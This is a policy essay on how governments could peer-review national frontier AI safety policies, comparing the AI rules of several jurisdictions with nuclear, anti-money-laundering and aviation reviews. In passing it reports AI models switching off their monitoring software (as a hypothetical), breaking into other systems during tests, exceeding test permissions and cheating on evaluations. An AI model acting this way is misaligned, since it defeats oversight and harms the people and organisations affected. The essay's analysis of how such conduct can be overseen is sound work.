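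A Chinese ministry could therefore bring a substantial file to a peer review, though much of it would be about what chatbots say. A 2024 technical standard for the assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The file would contain less about cyberattacks or loss of control. An official framework from September 2025 does discuss these dangers, but it is guidance rather than law.

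The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without having to register it under these rules. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, might still allow officials to investigate, but only if they had a reason to.

### What governments have never received

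The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical case. A company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it. In the second month, its engineers notice that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it.

The European Commission would probably know that the model existed, because the company has to notify it about the computing power used in training. It might not hear about the switched-off monitoring until the company submitted its report on the model at release, unless the behaviour caused a serious incident. California could learn of it sooner, from the company's next summary of risks from internal use, or from an incident report within 15 days if the behaviour met the definition of a critical safety incident. But the company would write both documents, and state officials would have no right under SB 53 to see the logs.

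US federal officials might not receive the model until the sixth month, after the company had fixed the problem. The British institute would find out if the company told it or if the behaviour appeared in a test. China's rules for public services would not yet apply.

The governments also differ in what they could do once they knew. The Commission could demand documents and evaluate the model. Chinese officials could ask for an explanation once the company offered the service to the public. California would probably have to open an investigation into a suspected violation. The British institute could only request cooperation. The US executive order doesn't let federal officials demand anything either, but after the action against Anthropic a company might hesitate to refuse a request.

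A host government can obtain records from a company later only if the company has kept them. American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). SB 53's five-year rule applies only to material that a company has removed from a published document. If a company deletes its monitoring data after three months, the host government cannot obtain it for reviewers after that, even if the company cooperates fully.

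Sometimes a company doesn't know what its own records contain. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had both reported break-ins by their own models during safety tests (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Before then, a government could have asked every developer for a complete list of incidents and received lists that omitted these cases.

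## What can reviewers learn without the developers' internal evidence?

Reviewers can usually tell from documents whether a government has the legal powers it needs to oversee frontier AI, and they can learn a fair amount about its regulator. They cannot establish whether AI companies follow the rules, or how dangerous the models still are, because most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

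A document review relies on published texts and on what the host government chooses to report. An EU-style peer review adds two days of discussion and usually a site visit, but it wouldn't give reviewers access to a developer's records.

### Five questions in one

Anyone who asks whether a national AI safety policy is good is asking several things at once:

1. Does the law give the government the powers it needs?
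2. Is the regulator able and independent?
3. Does the regulator use its powers?
4. Do developers comply?
5. Is the remaining risk acceptable?

A country can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether each new model can attack computer networks, and to hold back any model that scores above a limit. The regulator may have excellent staff who inspect every developer once a year, but a developer could still run the tests carelessly between inspections. Or parliament could set the limit too high, and the models would be dangerous even though every developer obeyed the law.

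Documents can answer some of these questions much better than others:

| Question | What documents can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Who must report, what officials may inspect and what penalties they can impose | How courts would read an untested power; pressure that officials apply outside the law |
| Regulator | Budget, number of staff, who appoints its head and who can dismiss them | How skilled the staff are; whether ministers or companies lean on them |
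| Use of powers | Published inspections, fines and decisions | Private warnings and requests; the reasons for inaction |
| Compliance | Whether developers have published what the law requires | Whether the published material is true and complete |
| Remaining risk | Whether the government has stated how much risk it accepts | How large the risk is |

The main difficulty with the first question is that a government can get what it wants by other means, as US officials did when they used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The host can help a great deal with the third question because it has the records of its own inspections and decisions. Without them, reviewers may misjudge a regulator that has never fined anyone, since the companies it supervises might be obeying the law or it might never have checked.

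The fifth question is partly factual and partly political. Nobody can estimate the size of the risk without evidence about the models. It is up to governments to decide whether a risk of that size is acceptable, and reviewers without that evidence can at least ask whether the host has decided.

Reviewers can also use a bad answer to an earlier question to draw conclusions about the later ones. If a regulator has no right to see models or records, the government cannot know whether developers comply. Reviewers can conclude much less from a good answer, because a regulator with every power it needs may still miss a breach. Documents are therefore better evidence that a policy is inadequate than that it is adequate.

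### What reviewers can find on paper

Reviewers can find some weaknesses in a national policy without seeing developers' internal evidence. For example, a regulator might promise to test all 15 frontier models that companies release in its country each year. If each test takes four people six weeks, the work comes to 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff at 45 working weeks a year. Reviewers could tell from the staff list and test schedule alone that a regulator with five testers cannot keep this promise.

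Reviewers can check deadlines just as easily. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the EU's code of practice allows as little as two for the most serious ones. Californian officials might have a good reason for their deadline, or might not have considered the difference before European colleagues asked about it.

Reviewers can compare published policies to find omissions that a reader rarely notices in a single document. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Eight explain when the company would halt development.

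Only seven of the twelve companies committed to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Without it, a model can look safer than it is. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had no such commitment at the time, and someone reading only NVIDIA's policy could easily have missed the omission.

Reviewers can also learn from comparing the wording of companies' thresholds. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps a novice make a known biological threat. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under Meta's wording, a dangerous model could perhaps stay below the threshold if a competitor's model already offered the same help, whereas OpenAI's baseline is fixed. A government that relies on companies' own thresholds should know about this difference, and its peers could point it out without seeing any test results.

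However, reviewers can spot an omission this way only if somebody else has included the missing item. If every country's law ignores models that companies use only internally, comparing the laws will not reveal the gap.

Reviewers can also check whether an argument supports its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that people tend to answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully.

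Anthropic had given METR some non-public material, so readers of the public report might not have caught all of this. But most of the objections don't depend on such material. For example, an official from a peer country could ask a ministry how many people answered its survey and what answers the form allowed.

#### When preparing for outsiders exposes a gap

The evidence for mirror effects in the EU reviews came mostly from people's memories. A recent case at Anthropic is easier to document.

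Anthropic found the three break-ins it reported in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

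Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing its records for somebody else. A host government could produce a similar effect by asking each developer to compile its incident records before a review, even if the reviewers would never see them. The effect would probably be weaker if the government asked only for a summary, since Anthropic made its discovery by handling the records themselves.

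#### Preparing for the wrong estimate

Reviewers can also learn something relevant to the fifth question without knowing how dangerous the models are. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) suggest that governments should focus less on predicting the probability of harm when they lack the evidence. They could instead make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm spreads and stay able to change course as they learn more.

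A government can show its peers much of how it has prepared for harm from AI. If its policy assumes that frontier models will make cyberattacks more frequent, for example, reviewers can ask whether hospitals have practised working without their computers, and who would decide to disconnect a water company from the internet. The host country can answer most of these questions without a developer's help. But good preparation is only a partial substitute for knowing the risk, because a country might not recover from the worst harms however well it had prepared.

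### Where documents run out

On the last two questions, a developer's claim can be repeated several times without anyone checking it. For example, a company might tell the regulator that it monitors all internal use of its models. The regulator repeats this in the host country paper, the thematic expert quotes the paper, and the reviewers discuss it, all with no evidence beyond the company's word.

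The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which published safeguards could have misled reviewers. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The filters did not run on some contractors' conversations until April 2026, and the company disclosed this in a report that August. Before that report, a reviewer or regulator who relied on the published safeguards and had no access to the company's systems would have learned that the filters existed, but not that they missed some conversations.

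Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure. But outsiders can't tell how many similar lapses other developers have missed or kept to themselves, so a review that relied on disclosures could make an open company look worse than a secretive one.

A host government can answer part of the fifth question itself if it has its own access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and reported in August 2026 that the model had sometimes gone beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release were off, so the result does not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

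No one could have predicted that result from a description of the institute's testing programme, but the institute has now published it, so visiting officials can discuss it and ask what the institute changed afterwards. According to Anthropic, internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. Reviewers could therefore learn about both the model and the regulator from this incident without seeing any of the developer's own evidence.

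### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review of a company's document is a useful test of both sides of the argument. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers from its models as of 15 July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

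Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed misalignment that is both severe and widespread. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining problems. An outsider can examine how the claims fit together and whether the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. But several of the claims depend on internal tests, and the case for the safeguards depends partly on how well Anthropic monitors its own use of the models.

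Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

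METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in it would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

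This was also a document review, but the document was private. The reviewers saw no logs and interviewed nobody. They still found serious weaknesses in the argument, which supports the case for reading documents closely. The extra material did not lead them to disagree with the overall rating Anthropic had given publicly.

The withheld examples matter more than the low rating suggests, because that rating rested mainly on what the models could not yet do. As the models improve, that reason will stop applying, and governments will need to rely much more on monitoring for safety. The public evidence gave too favourable an impression of that monitoring. A ministry that had read only the public version would have passed this impression on to its peers in good faith.

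One review cannot show how often this happens. Withheld material might sometimes improve an outsider's opinion, and a company can have honest reasons for removing an example, such as to avoid publishing a guide to evading its monitoring. METR could tell the public that its opinion of the monitoring had worsened without publishing the examples. A host regulator with the internal version could do the same for its peers, if the company or the law allowed it.

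### How assessors' findings change with access

METR has had very different levels of access in its assessments of several models and companies since 2025, so comparing its findings gives some idea of what reviewers gain from more access. The comparison is rough because the models, the questions and METR's methods changed too. METR also has an interest in showing that access matters, since it depends on companies for access and on supporters for funding.

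#### Testing from outside

In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model through an API. METR also had background knowledge from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

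METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with earlier progress, and information from Anthropic supported this. But METR noted that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. Access to the company's files would not have fixed that shortage. Reviewers could ask a government institute whether its tests are still hard enough that the newest model fails some of them. If they aren't, the institute can show that a model is capable but not where its abilities end.

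#### Written answers

A little inside information can help outsiders interpret the evidence they already have. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions that METR called an assurance checklist. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating.

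A peer review could easily copy the checklist. The host would send every developer the same questions in advance and show the reviewers as much of the answers as it could. The answers would still be the developers' own claims, but a developer is less likely to get a precise claim wrong by honest mistake. A company that says "We test our models thoroughly" commits itself to almost nothing, whereas a statement that it released the same model it tested can turn out to be false.

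Additional evidence can make assessors less worried. In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, though it would probably have rejected it based on the company's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The company's report had made the risk look harder to rule out than it was, and some of the evidence that corrected this was public.

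Anthropic also revised the report during that review. It had done the same earlier in the year with a report on sabotage by its models. METR (2026) reviewed a version from 11 February and received another on 3 March. Outsiders who can comment before a document is final may therefore improve the version everyone else reads.

#### Access across whole companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) told its supporters that the broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also thought assessing a company periodically was much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model at release. A national review could apply this last idea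 even without deep access, by asking how the government oversees models throughout the year.

#### Close to a threshold

Access can matter most when a company is close to one of its own limits. Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

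The public sentence contained nothing false, but a reader could have imagined a factor of 1.2, and a regulator would plan quite differently for 1.2 than for 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

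Even assessors with extensive access may remain unsure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Peer reviewers should therefore not assume that the companies' confidential files contain a clear answer.

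In these cases, more access rarely led METR to think that a company's models were much more dangerous than the company had said. It more often affected how confident METR was, why it thought the risk was low, and how soon it thought that might change. A government would need this information to decide whether to hire inspectors this year or in three years.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much a clean review should reassure anyone. It uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The size of the update depends on how often a review would report a problem when one exists and how often it would report one when none does.

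Let the chance that developers are breaching a policy's limits be 30 per cent before the review. Suppose a document review raises the alarm in 40 per cent of the cases where there is a breach and in 20 per cent of the cases where there isn't. Now imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Developers are breaching the limits in 300 of them, and the review comes out clean in 180 of those. In the other 700 countries, it comes out clean in 560. A clean result therefore occurs 740 times, and 180 of those times there is a breach:

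0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24 per cent

Without internal evidence, a clean result lowers the chance of a breach only from 30 to 24 per cent. If the reviewers also had internal evidence, and so raised the alarm in 85 per cent of cases with a breach and 10 per cent of cases without one, a clean result would lower the chance from 30 to about 7 per cent.

Documents are much more useful for judging whether the law lacks a necessary power. Suppose the initial chance that it does is also 30 per cent. Reviewers who read the law carefully might notice 95 per cent of missing powers and wrongly report one in 5 per cent of sound laws. If they then report nothing missing, the chance that the law lacks a necessary power falls to about 2 per cent.

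| Possible problem | Evidence | Alarm if the problem exists | Alarm if it doesn't | Chance of the problem after a clean review | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers breach the limits | Documents | 40% | 20% | 24% | 46% |
| Developers breach the limits | Documents and internal evidence | 85% | 10% | 7% | 78% |
| The law lacks a necessary power | Documents | 95% | 5% | 2% | 89% |

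Whether lowering the estimated chance of a breach from 30 to 24 per cent is useful depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a neighbouring government will accept the host's safety tests, instead of running its own, only if that chance is below 10 per cent. A document review leaves the chance at 24 or 46 per cent, so the government will refuse whatever the reviewers find. Internal evidence could change that decision. But if the government would accept anything below 35 per cent, the document review might be enough.

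An alarm can also be a reason to look further. A regulator with time to inspect only a few developers should start where the documents look worst, even though more than half of the alarms in this example are false.

#### What happens if the numbers change

The host's choice of evidence could make a clean review uninformative. If a careful host can present its policy so well that reviewers raise the alarm in only 20 per cent of cases where there is a breach, down from 40, they will raise it equally often whether or not there is a breach. A clean result then leaves the chance of a breach unchanged at 30 per cent.

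Repeating the document review would help less than one might hope, because the reviews would not be independent. Six delegations that read the same company statement would all miss the same false sentence. If the reviews were independent, six clean results in a row would bring the chance down to about 7 per cent, as low as a single clean review with internal evidence.

The figures for internal evidence may also be too generous. METR read the internal version of Anthropic's report and was still not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk. If reviewers with internal evidence caught only half of the breaches, with false alarms still at 10 per cent, a clean result would leave about a 19 per cent chance of a breach. That is only a little lower than the chance after a clean review of documents alone, so access to internal evidence would be much less useful without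 good methods for using it.

### When people take a clean review as proof of safety

Many people would conclude from a clean review of a country's AI policy that its AI models were safe. In the worked example, they would be basing that conclusion on a fall of six percentage points.

The mistake could do harm. A finance ministry might turn down a request for more inspectors because foreign experts had already approved the arrangements. Companies could cite the review when opposing stricter rules. If the clean result made officials less likely to look for breaches, the country could be worse off than if there had been no review.

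People already disagree about this in the case of METR. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier developer to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access like an employee's, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

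METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings does not fully answer Gyges's criticism, which concerns what the arrangement can accomplish. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, but it cannot make the company do anything about it. Visiting officials would have weaker ties to the companies than METR does, but they would have no more authority over the companies and would probably know less about the models.

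The usual reply is that reviewers can prevent misunderstanding by stating what they examined. METR does this prominently, as it did at the top of its October review. The spring assessment of four companies opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The November assessment opens by warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. A careful reader can therefore give the two assessments different weight.

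Politicians and journalists tend to quote the verdict, so less careful readers may never see these statements. Careful readers learn that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the result. Brinsa complained that in November the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

A statement of the review's scope would work better if nobody could quote the verdict without it. The simplest way to do this is to answer the five questions separately and give no overall verdict. The first paragraph of a synthesis report might read: "We found no important gaps in the law. The regulator has too few testers to meet its own targets. We did not examine whether developers comply." A minister could still quote the first sentence alone, but an opposition politician or an NGO could point to the third.

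Reviewers could also explain why they left a question unanswered. If the regulator holds the developers' reports but chose not to share them, reviewers can ask it to share them next time. If it has never received any reports, reviewers have found a weakness in the policy itself and can recommend a legal duty for developers to provide them.

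## How do other international reviews reach evidence that governments and firms hold?

International reviews that go beyond reading documents mostly do so by sending reviewers to interview the regulated firms and visit their sites. The host government usually has to invite the reviewers, and it arranges much of what they see. But a plant manager or a banker can contradict the official account of a policy, which a government's own paper is unlikely to do.

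### Nuclear safety on paper

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, provides for a large document review. By April 2026 it had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. About every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, such as having an independent regulator and testing its emergency plans. The parties read one another's reports, send written questions and then meet in Vienna for two weeks.

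The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) describes the latest round. Reports were due in September 2025, questions in mid-December and answers in mid-March. At the April meeting the parties split into seven groups, each with countries that had large, small and no nuclear programmes. Every group had to reach consensus on its findings about each member. Together the groups named 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions.

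The parties asked 5,481 written questions and answered 5,246 of them on time. EU reviewers have to come up with most of their questions during a two-day meeting, and the host's officials may not know the answers. Written questions would suit AI reviews better, because a ministry could ask a developer for the information before the meeting. An AI review would need a shorter timetable, though, since a new model can come out between the question and the answer.

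Many countries take little part. In the latest round, 13 parties sent no report and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant. The groups also judged countries by different standards, despite checklists meant to prevent this.

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do not examine individual plants, and they have acknowledged that they rely on each country to give accurate and complete information. The main benefit they get from the process is therefore learning. For *Nuclear Safety* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 64 parties. Nearly all of the 32 that completed the survey called the convention useful. Chinese and Pakistani officials said in interviews that it had influenced their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent. American officials said that regulators and plant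 operators thought harder about routine procedures because foreign colleagues would read about them, an effect similar to the EU's mirror effect.

These are the participants' own opinions, and half of the survey respondents said the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful. The convention also has no sanctions. In 2010 Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type. The EU, by contrast, had got Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close eight unsafe Soviet-designed reactors by making closure a condition of membership.

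### Nuclear safety on site

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" refer to these inspections. On safety, however, the agency normally waits for an invitation. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington) found that, as of 1997, the agency had never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it had even replaced the word "inspections" in its safety rules with "safety missions".

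The agency offers two main kinds of mission. One examines how safely a particular plant operates. The other examines the national regulator, which makes it the closer model for a review of AI policy. GAO counted 44 missions to regulators in 26 countries between 1992 and 2009.

Japan hosted an IAEA review of its nuclear regulator in 2007. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the regulator first assessed itself against the agency's safety standards, and a small team came in February to check the self-assessment and choose the issues to discuss. In June, ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff spent six days in Japan interviewing officials, meeting industry representatives and watching Japanese inspectors at work in a nuclear power plant. The agency describes this kind of mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for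 regulators to learn from one another. Its purpose is therefore close to that of an EU peer review, but the reviewers get better evidence.

The team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework and praised the regulator for thoroughly investigating major incidents. It recommended clarifying how the regulator and a second official body divided their work and keeping relations with the industry frank but formal.

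Less than four years later, a tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. According to the International Business Times, the IAEA's final report found that a new method applied between 2007 and 2009 had predicted an earthquake that could send a tsunami into the plant. The operator, TEPCO, had not acted on the warning. The mission could hardly have discovered this in June 2007, since it was reviewing the regulator and at least some of the analysis came later. Reviewers visiting an AI safety institute would likewise be unlikely to find out about a test that a developer ran after they left.

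The 2007 mission did raise the issue of the regulator's inspections, but Japan never acted on it, according to a Japanese official who assisted another IAEA team in 2016 (Claims Journal, 2016). The 2016 team found the inspection rules complex and rigid. Its leader, Philippe Jamet, said that at any plant "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want".

Freer inspections might not have prevented the accident. Still, Japan had nine years to deal with a weakness that foreign experts had pointed out, and nobody could make it do so. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan criticised the government for limiting the scope of the 2007 review and not applying for the follow-up mission. It contrasted this with the head of Sweden's nuclear regulator, who, after his own agency carried out an inadequate review, asked outsiders to assess it and took their advice. In 2020, Japan did host a follow-up to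 the 2016 mission. According to the IAEA, it covered the same areas.

### Money laundering: the law and its results

The FATF, which sets standards against money laundering, gives every country two sets of ratings. The first covers the country's laws, including whether it has adopted each of the FATF's 40 recommendations, such as making banks report suspicious transactions. The second covers 11 results that the laws are supposed to produce. For example, assessors check whether the police use the banks' reports and whether courts convict money launderers.

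The assessors are mostly officials from other countries. They study the laws in advance, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing ministers' staff, financial supervisors, police, prosecutors, and the banks and other businesses that have to follow the rules. If a supervisor says it inspects all high-risk banks every year, but managers at three of those banks cannot remember an inspection, the assessors know which records to ask for.

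Countries on the FATF's public "grey list" agree to a plan of reforms, and the FATF monitors their progress. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. If that is roughly right, governments have a strong reason to get off the list. But the estimate reflects how investors and banks respond, and does not show that criminals launder less money afterwards.

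Critics say that governments tailor what they do to the assessment. A government that expects assessors can pass missing laws, coach its officials and collect its most flattering statistics. The FATF's own figures partly support this criticism. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, but that many still had substantial difficulty taking effective action. These preparations can still do some good, because a law passed to impress assessors stays in force after the assessment.

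Measuring results is difficult too. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors rely on indicators such as convictions and confiscated assets, and a government can increase both without reducing the crime much. The rules have also had unintended consequences, which the FATF began a project to study in 2021. For example, some governments have restricted charities in the name of preventing terrorist financing.

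An AI review could use the two sets of ratings without the list. Reviewers might rate a country's testing law highly but decline to rate its results because no developer would talk to them. Separate ratings would at least keep a good law from making up for missing evidence.

### Development aid and aviation

The OECD's reviews of development aid show that reviews can be compulsory and still friendly. According to the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2021* (2021), every member of its Development Assistance Committee must be reviewed every five to six years and also serve as a reviewer. Two members review each country, with help from OECD staff.

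The review team spends four or five days at the headquarters of the country's aid ministry or agency. It also talks to parliamentarians, the national audit authority and non-governmental organisations. It then usually spends about a week in a country that receives the aid, to see how the policies work in practice. The government under review proposes three to six countries for this visit, so it has some control over what the team sees, but less than an EU host that picks the only site. The government's partners also send the team written assessments of its strengths and weaknesses.

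Later reviews check what the government has done about earlier recommendations. Between reviews, the government can publish a response within six months and agree to a mid-term review within three years, but both are voluntary. The EU reviews had no equivalent. For AI policy, five years between reviews would be far too long.

In the mid-1990s, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) assessed countries that volunteered, and in 1999 it introduced compulsory regular audits for every member. A voluntary programme can easily miss the countries with the weakest oversight, because they have the most to lose by inviting an audit. ICAO's auditors question the national aviation authority, look at its records and visit companies to see how it supervises them. The country then has to submit a plan to correct the problems they found.

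Aviation authorities had worked under agreed technical standards for decades when they accepted this. Governments that supervise AI have not, so they would probably have to start with volunteers. But from the beginning, they could require any government that sends reviewers to host a review itself within a fixed time.

### What an AI review could borrow

Five methods from these reviews and from research on verification could give reviewers of AI policies better evidence than published documents do. The methods have different drawbacks, and a review could combine several of them.

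| Device | What it adds to a document review | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential annex | Reports and test results in the government's files | The public sees less than the reviewers | Small if the government already has the material | The host's and often the developer's |
| Cleared reviewers | Classified tests and detailed records | Reviewers cannot tell their own colleagues everything | Possibly months for security checks | The host's for each reviewer, and perhaps the developer's |
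| Interviews with developers | A second account of what the regulator does | Small if the questions are about the regulator | A few days | The developers' |
| Observed inspection | The regulator at work on real records | Visitors may see trade secrets | Weeks of preparation | The host's, and the developer's if the host has no power to inspect |
| Technical verification | Strong evidence for a few precise claims | Small if the method works | Years for some methods | Everyone's agreement on the claims and the tools |

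#### Confidential annexes and cleared reviewers

Most of the parties to the nuclear convention that GAO surveyed and interviewed thought confidentiality was critical to the review process. About two thirds of survey respondents opposed letting the public watch the meetings. Some officials said confidentiality had made their countries' reports more comprehensive. But most respondents wanted the public to have more access to the results, and French officials suggested letting the media into the opening and closing sessions.

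The convention has since become more open. Each country's report from the 2026 meeting was to go online 90 days after the meeting ended, unless that country objected. The aid reviews also separate what reviewers say in private from what they publish. At the end of the visit to headquarters, the team gives its preliminary findings only to the government.

An AI review could work similarly, with a public report and a confidential annex for incident reports and test results. The public report should state whether the annex made the reviewers more or less confident in the policy, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Otherwise a government could hide embarrassing evidence in the annex.

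The host's legal right to share this material varies, and an annex contains only what the government already has and decides to include.

Some evidence is too sensitive to circulate even in an annex. The host could show it to two or three reviewers who had passed a security check and signed a nondisclosure agreement. They might sit in a secure room to read the results of a classified cyber test, and tell the other reviewers only whether the results supported the host's account. This would work best between close allies, who may already accept one another's security clearances. A government might refuse a reviewer from a country with competing AI companies, which could exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

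Cleared reviewers would also learn things they couldn't use at home. A British official who learned in Washington of a better way to test models might not be allowed to explain it to colleagues in London. That is a serious drawback in a review whose purpose is learning, so the host should decide before the visit which methods reviewers may take home.

#### Interviews with developers

Reviewers can ask a developer's staff about the regulator without asking for the company's secrets. They might ask when officials last requested something the company had not offered, how long the company took to provide it, and whether it changed a model as a result. If the regulator claims to question developers closely but none of them can remember a difficult question, reviewers have reason to doubt the claim.

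Companies would have their own reasons to slant their answers. A developer that likes having a lenient regulator could praise it, and one that wants weaker rules could exaggerate the burden. Reviewers should therefore ask several developers the same questions and meet them without the regulator present. They could also send out a short form in advance, as the aid reviews do with a government's partners, and hear from former employees and outside testers.

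The host could involve companies even earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, jointly produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the American submission to the nuclear convention. A joint report on AI could include facts that the government lacks, but the reviewers would need to know which parts the companies wrote.

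Interviews need no new technology, and reviewers could arrange them quickly in a voluntary review. The main obstacle is that developers can refuse. In a country with one or two frontier developers, a single refusal could leave reviewers with almost nobody to interview.

#### Watching the host inspect

Foreign reviewers don't have to inspect a company themselves. In Japan in 2007, they watched the regulator's inspectors instead. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, an IAEA team reviewed how Japan was assessing the safety of its nuclear plants, and visited the Ohi power station to see an example.

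In an AI review, the host's institute could check a developer's monitoring records while the visitors watched. The visitors would see how the institute chose its sample, what it asked for and how it reacted if a file was missing. They might not need to read the records themselves. This arrangement would suit the European Commission better than the British institute, which would need the company to agree.

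The host could stage such an inspection by choosing a well-run company and warning it months ahead. The visitors could make this harder by choosing at the last minute which dates' records to check. Even then, if a company's monitoring had failed in five weeks of the past year, checking one randomly chosen week would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, and checking four would have about a 34 per cent chance. The visitors would learn more about the quality of the regulator's inspections than about the company's safety.

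#### Technical verification

Technical tools might eventually let a developer prove a claim to reviewers without giving them its records. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments. It first turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three approaches that it presents as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

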